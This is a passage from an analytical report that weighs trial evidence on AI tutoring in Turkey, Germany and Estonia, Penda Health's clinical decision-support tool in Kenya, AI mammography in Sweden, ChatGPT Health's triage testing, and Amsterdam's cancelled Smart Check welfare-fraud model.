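| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | High school | Practice problems | Same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | High school | None (hints only) | Same session | No clear difference |
| Fischer and colleagues, full access | University | None | Straight after study | 0.34 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues, delayed access | University | None | Straight after study | 0.13 SD higher, not significant |
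| Contractor and Reyes | University | An essay | Straight after, then a week later | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD |
| OpenAI, study mode | University | None | After study sessions | 15% higher in one subject, unclear in the other |

The timing of the test does not explain the conflicting results from Turkey and Berlin, because both groups of researchers tested learners almost immediately. The length of study is also an unlikely explanation, since neither trial involved more than a few hours. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference by subject, length of study or type of test. It covers only higher education, though, and a pooled analysis can easily miss real differences between small groups of studies.

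Age may matter, because younger pupils may find it harder to keep working when they can easily get the answer. The clear harm appeared among teenagers, and Fischer and colleagues found that the tutor helped most when students knew little about the subject but said they rarely procrastinated. However, the pupils in the LearnLM trial were just as young and did well, with an adult reading every message.

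The most convincing explanation is that AI does harm only when it can do the students' work and they have a reason to let it. The Turkish pupils' practice problems counted towards their grades, so an answer from GPT Base could earn them marks. The Berlin students earned money only by remembering the text. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of Chinese secondary pupils that is consistent with this explanation. In that study, AI lowered exam scores mainly among pupils who finished their homework fastest. Those who used AI but took as long as classmates without it scored the same as them.

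None of these researchers varied the incentive. A trial could test the explanation directly by counting practice towards the grade for half the pupils and not for the others. If the explanation is right, withholding answers makes sense for graded homework but much less sense for a student revising for an exam, who may just need a quick, clear explanation.

### Pupils who never log in

A tutor can't help or harm pupils who don't use it, and many don't. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform with 355 primary pupils in two American school districts. Every pupil was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among those working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, whereas the provider says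 benefits usually begin at 30 minutes a week.

The other pupils had a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. They read 71% to 80% more stories than the pupils working alone, but this was only one to four extra minutes a week. Their reading scores did not improve. Among the pupils working alone, those who used the platform tended to be higher achievers already.

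Low use also makes a good tutor's effect hard to detect in a trial. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning. If only a fifth of pupils with access used a tutor enough to gain that much, and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.04. A trial would need roughly 10,000 pupils in each group to detect an effect that small, before adjusting for earlier scores.

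### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has tried to introduce a limited tutor nationwide through a programme called AI Leap, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so officials did not think a ban was credible. AI Leap worked with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu on an app that uses ChatGPT's technology but responds differently. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

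Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short. It gives short answers, in Estonian except in language lessons, and can direct a student who shows signs of distress to local support services. AI Leap also insisted that nobody train the underlying model on students' conversations.

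The original plan had little staging for students. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), from the EU's network on education systems, reported that 3,000 teachers and 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 would get AI tools on 1 September 2025. But Estonia had no rules for protecting minors' data in such an app, so the student launch slipped by several months, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. A change in the law in December allowed the launch to go ahead. In the meantime, teachers had received training and premium chatbot accounts, and about 900 students had tried the app between October and December. All the students in the programme got access in late January 2026.

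The trial users liked being asked questions instead of being given finished answers. Their approval is weak evidence of learning, given how inaccurately the Turkish pupils judged their own progress. A test with 900 students could also easily miss a serious problem that affected fewer than 1 in 300.

By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them, or nearly one in five eligible students, used the app each week. AI Leap says it isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, but its chief executive, Ivo Visak, has acknowledged that students already carry a device that answers everything. In the Turkish trial, pupils assigned GPT Tutor could not open GPT Base instead. If the app responds with a question when an Estonian student has an essay due the next day, the student can switch to an ordinary chatbot in seconds, so the app's limits may have the least effect when students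 are most tempted to skip the work.

Take-up also depended on the school. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper, reports that an interviewer who spoke to 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools found wide gaps between the schools. In some, people did not know how to create an account. AI Leap also held discussions with 950 students in 18 schools. The students most often said that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

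The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the programme's risks between January and June 2026. The AI Leap Foundation commissioned the work, which AI Leap calls independent. The experts read documents, interviewed people involved and described 12 risks. Some concern education, such as weaker relationships between teachers and students or less reliable assessment. Others concern Estonian language and culture, data breaches, and price rises by a foreign supplier. The experts concluded that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. They did not measure how often any of these problems occurs. They began in the month that students got the app, so their advice could influence only later stages.

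A randomised trial run by the University of Tartu with Stanford University and OpenAI will test whether students learn more. The researchers plan to combine standardised tests with students' chat logs and to track motivation, persistence and how well students manage their own study. OpenAI describes a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, which is about the number needed to detect an average gain of 0.04 standard deviations. Apolitical reported that findings were due later in 2026. Because OpenAI supplies the technology and helps to evaluate it, the most persuasive measure would be exams that students take without AI help and that Estonian schools set and mark themselves. A comparison group is harder to find when every upper secondary school has access from the start, so the researchers may have to compare versions of the app, or students who receive different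 amounts of encouragement to use it.

AI Leap has applied different standards to its next stages. The 2025 plan scheduled vocational schools for 2026 regardless of what the trial found, and that expansion began in September. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme also started training teachers in basic schools, which take pupils up to grade nine, but did not give those pupils the app. Visak said in the same article that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. AI Leap's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told an Irish parliamentary committee that, for primary pupils, the programme was waiting for an impact study, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

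## An AI safety net for clinicians in Kenya: fewer errors, no clear gain for patients

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Unlike Estonia's AI Leap, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians rather than to everyone at once, and the rest worked without it.

AI Consult's users are clinical officers, who train for about three years and often see patients without a senior colleague to ask. Penda itself decided what the tool could do and who would get it. Ethics committees and health authorities approved the research, but Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

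### From a button to a background check

Penda first tried simpler software. In 2019 and 2020, it built decision trees into its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality improvement work. But the reminders covered only a small share of the conditions clinicians see.

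The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, used a language model to give feedback when a clinician pressed a button and chose what it should cover. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly selected cases, scoring the model's advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to score. The audit was a reasonable basis for more testing but weak evidence that the tool was safe. The reviewers worked for the company that was building it, and by the rule of three, finding no harmful advice in 99 cases is still consistent with a rate of about 3%.

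Low uptake was a more immediate problem. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors saw many cases in which they did not follow correct, useful advice. A tool that clinicians must activate with a button also does little for those who are confidently wrong, because they see no reason to press it.

Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes with an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour and an explanation. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything.

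### How Penda set the alerts

Too many unhelpful warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people stop reading them. Unlike a safety classifier, AI Consult has no numerical cut-off to adjust, so Penda changed its alerts by rewriting GPT-4o's instructions, which define each colour and give examples.

Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for this information, but providing all of it would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the rule. Its engineers also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the next part of the notes before the clinician had finished writing it, which produced another red alert.

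They fixed that loop before launch, but some problems appeared only with real patients. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Responses also slowed once dozens of clinicians used the tool at the same time. A late warning is much less useful because the clinician may have already explained the plan to the patient and sent them to the pharmacy. Penda reworked the code until the average response took less than three seconds.

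Penda found these faults during a month-long induction period that began on 30 January 2025. It had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive AI Consult. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", generating and storing alerts without displaying them. Penda could therefore compare how often clinicians in each group ended a visit with a red alert unresolved.

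At first, both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, even though only one group could see them. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and in March began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers' and praised those who used the tool well. By the end of the rollout in mid-April, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

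The tool's effect on treatment errors also grew, from a 4% reduction during induction to 13% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but by then Penda had also repaired the software, and clinicians had had a month to practise. No group got the repaired tool without coaching, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from coaching.

Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group showed no such fall. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. The clinicians may have been learning medicine, or how to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag. To find out whether they kept any new skill, Penda would have had to switch the tool off and test them, as the researchers in Turkey did with their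 pupils.

### Fewer errors in the records

The headline figure for the first study of the rollout is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits, which 108 doctors rated on a five-point scale without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

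After the induction period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 29,000 fewer visits with treatment errors.

However, the raters judged only written records. If a clinician asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer, the record looked as if they had never asked. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better note-taking rather than better care. This problem is most serious for errors of history-taking, which had the largest reduction, 32%. Longer notes are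 less likely to explain the drop in wrongly prescribed medicines.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for more treatment (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

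The median visit also lasted longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, a large difference for a busy clinic.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, and Penda found no harm caused by the tool's advice in any of them. Two of the patients in the reports had died. One was an infant with low oxygen levels, seen early in the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group. AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending a closer heart and lung examination, but the clinician could not see them because the tool was in shadow mode. Nobody can know whether the warnings would have saved this patient. The comparison group in a trial always goes without a possible benefit, but there is rarely such a specific record of what was withheld.

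### The randomised trial

In March 2025, before the first rollout had ended, the global health non-profit PATH (2025) announced a larger trial of whether AI Consult helps patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in designing the trial or analysing the results, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides the treatment of whole groups, here all the patients of one clinician. Randomising individual patients would not have worked well, because clinicians could have applied what they learned from the tool's alerts to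 patients they treated without it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported problems. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

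Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

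The raw rates slightly favour the comparison group, while the adjusted ratio favours AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this, but the uneven mix of clinics probably does. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this could reverse the result:

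| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has a higher failure rate overall because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic, so it gives a better estimate of AI Consult's effect.

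The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) doesn't establish a benefit. It was not statistically significant, and it comes from a statistical model, while the AI group actually had eight more failures than the other group. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

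### What the trial was too small to exclude

The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. A tool that checks notes would have to be very good to achieve that. The central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

At 400,000 visits a year, the central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 visits would mean 2,000 fewer failures, while one more per 1,000 would mean 400 extra. Running GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for that many visits. If the central estimate is right, Penda would pay about $8 in model fees for each failure prevented, which is very cheap even if staff time and software multiply the cost several times. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. The financial case for keeping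 AI Consult is therefore fairly good, although its effect on patients' health is uncertain.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no death or hospital admission attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The paper's abstract calls the assistance "safe", but its discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

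### Why better notes need not mean better health

The panel of Kenyan doctors also rated 2,000 records from the trial. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses and treatment plans. This supports the first study's finding, and the funding did not come from OpenAI. But the researchers checked some specific decisions and found no clear improvement. Among feverish patients, for example, clinicians used antibiotics correctly 42% of the time with the tool and 46% without it. With only 315 such patients, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

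Ratings of records measure the process of care, and several things can weaken their connection with patients' health. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a clinic would recover whatever the clinician did. The first study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one such error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. That reduction could well be worthwhile, but a trial of this size could not detect it.

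Other benefits may appear too late for the trial to measure. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had missed it, the boy might still have recovered from his cold within 14 days, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

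Clinicians also have to act on the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. It considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. The advice was mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases.

Penda could make red alerts binding, but the panel also judged 4.2% of the advice to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician's freedom to refuse is a guardrail against such advice. Requiring a short written reason for each refusal would preserve that freedom and help Penda find its bad alerts, though clinicians would have to type more.

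The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, so its results may understate what AI Consult can do with coaching like Penda's in March. If some clinicians in the comparison group had used the tool during the earlier rollout, anything they learned would also have narrowed the gap. But many clinics that buy such a tool will not coach their staff so intensively, and the trial is probably a better guide for them. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback before AI Consult arrived. A clinic with worse care might gain more, or it might lack the staff and records to make the tool work.

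### Breast screening in Sweden

A larger trial in Sweden had a similar difficulty. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to breast screening by radiologists using AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

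Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help women, since some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better measure of benefit, because they include tumours that screening missed and tumours that grew quickly. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This trial had 11 times as many participants as the Kenyan one, and it still showed a clearer improvement in detection than in health.

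Sweden has a stronger practical case for adopting its tool, though, because interim results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. A health service can benefit from that as long as patients do no worse. AI Consult lengthened visits in the first study and made little difference to their length in the trial, so it can't be justified as a way to save clinicians' time.

### ChatGPT Health

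OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a product on 7 January that, unlike the Kenyan system, works without a clinician. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot and ask about their own health. People were already using it when the first independent test appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 medical cases they had written, each in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or insurance. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, typically by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In nearly 65% of non-urgent cases, it advised seeing a doctor unnecessarily. The researchers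 also found faults in its suicide-crisis alerts.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, in which the chatbot can ask follow-up questions and the patient can add details. The company also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

Later work supports part of this objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. With 16 variations of each, ChatGPT Health under-rated 33 of 64, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. The researchers gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

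| How the models received and answered the four cases | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|
| Original wording and answer format | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a single letter | 21% |

All the free-text answers scored as under-rating the urgency recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and most said when to go straight to an emergency department. Someone with possible diabetic complications might be told to check their blood sugar at once and go to hospital if it was high. The scoring counted this as a failure to recommend emergency care. Whether this advice would fail in practice depends on whether the patient has a meter and uses it.

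So 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. This does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in Australia, nor did they let patients answer the models' questions. In every format, most of the models under-rated the urgency of one asthma case. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the Mount Sinai study, said any doctor would send the patient in an asthma case to an emergency room, but a doctor who checked the later study did not agree that the asthma cases had to be emergencies.

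No independent retest of ChatGPT Health itself appears to have followed. In June, OpenAI said its free model now performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). On 23 July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to adults across the United States (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

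Access therefore widened in stages, and early testers gave OpenAI feedback. But OpenAI could not tell from this feedback whether users went to hospital when they needed to. A lottery for early access, with consent to follow people's medical records, would have created a comparison group much like Penda's. OpenAI would not have struggled to find the 139,000 people Mateen wanted for a trial, since more than 40 million a day were already asking ChatGPT about their health.

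## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that ended in cancellation

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applicants the city should investigate. Unlike pupils using a tutoring app or clinicians using AI Consult, applicants could not ignore or overrule it. The city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and cancelled it that November. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the fullest account, a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

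The city was trying to avoid repeating a national scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who enforce the childcare benefits scheme, adopted a partly self-learning model that flagged parents as likely to submit wrong information. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

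### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can delay money the applicant badly needs. Missed errors can also hurt recipients, who have to repay anything they were not entitled to. The city cared more about keeping people out of debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city projected that its model, Smart Check, would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, with fewer investigations.

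The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score for each application from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

### The guardrails, and the objection

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that builds its score from separate contributions, so staff can see which characteristics raised it. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in a public list of Dutch government algorithms, one enforcement officer would check whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second would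 investigate it, and someone in another department would make the final decision.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022, however, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop. It had first heard about the plan in late 2021. According to the city's account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, objected to the lack of democratic control, and considered the use of personal data out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find.

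The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so low that even a fairly accurate fraud detector would mostly flag honest people. Smart Check screened for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so a larger share of its flags should have been correct. In response to the advice, the project team removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

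### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran Smart Check on about a year of past applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Leaving out nationality had not prevented bias by nationality, because other characteristics can vary with it and the past investigations may have been biased.

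The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened any association the model had learned between errors and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

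The correction did not remove the bias against men, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. A researcher working at the City of Amsterdam had already concluded in 2020 that formulas for making algorithms fairer don't always work as promised, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* by CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

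Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, since it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them, compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But its flags were wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the Dutch.

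Both can be true because the groups had different base rates, meaning that different shares of them deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the city's test data. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows what happens when a city corrects one measure:

| | Group A | Group B, before correction | Group B, after correction |
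|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 360 | 320 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| Wrong flags as a share of sound applications | 20% | 45% | 30% |

Before the correction, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people in group B are more likely to face a needless investigation. The correction makes that risk equal across the two groups by flagging fewer people in group B, which also removes some correct flags. A flag is now more likely to be wrong in group A than in group B. Among people whose applications are sound, 30% in group B are still flagged, compared with 20% in group A.

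The first and third percentages can both be equal across the two groups only if the model wrongly flags nobody. The share of a whole group wrongly flagged is the share of its sound applications that the model flags, multiplied by the share of its applications that are sound, and group A has 600 sound applications while group B has 400. The city could equalise the first two percentages by cutting group B's correct flags to 240. Smart Check would then catch 60% of the errors in group A but only 40% of those in group B, leaving more people in group B with debts to repay.

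The base rates are uncertain too, because they depend on investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their bias would explain some of the apparent difference between the groups.

### The live pilot

City councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023. It began in April according to the city's documents, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and was over by the end of August. Smart Check scored every incoming application, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

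This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since 2022. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, but the chance of one finding a problem barely changed. The cut-off for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new biases.

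The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the detailed results behind its claims, which is a reason to trust its account of performance more. But neither side had a good comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, which fits the register's description better. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and half to Smart Check, it could have compared the two fairly.

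"Inconclusive" may well be the right word for the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting such a gap would require about 7,000 applications, which would take more than a year to collect at the pilot's pace.

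### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The project required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which it could not do. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

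The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered this in about three months, but the pilot gave little reason to expect those savings. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

### Did the safeguards work?

De Koning had treated Smart Check as an experiment that the city would drop if it failed. On that view, the safeguards worked. The city had decided in advance to measure bias, found a problem within months and ended the pilot, whereas the childcare scandal went on for years.

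Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised Amsterdam, thought the city should never have used the model on real people. He warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that biases within smaller groups would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project, partly because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's opposition.

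The pilot confirmed that fear but didn't settle the whole dispute. The Participation Council would presumably have objected to an unbiased model too, since it considered this use of personal data disproportionate. Whether the city may profile people who need its help is a question about rights, which better test results would not have answered. The city asked recipients for advice on that question but gave them no power over the decision.

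A narrower criticism holds even if the project was worth trying. The city had tested the first version on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. It could also have tested the corrected version without consequences, on new applications, as Penda did when it ran AI Consult in shadow mode. It might then have discovered the reversed biases before the model sent anyone to investigators. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. That is a good reason to look for it first in a test where a wrong flag has no effect on the applicant. The published accounts don't give the number of pilot applicants who were needlessly investigated or waited longer for their money.

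Ending the project did not remove the bias either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. Like the model in the pilot, they were biased against women and Dutch citizens, so they would also fail a standard that required certainty about discrimination. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so.

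### What Amsterdam has done since

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city still uses algorithms elsewhere. In *AVG Onderzoek*, a report for the campaign group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) counted 46 that the city listed as active. The city's algorithm register marks Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

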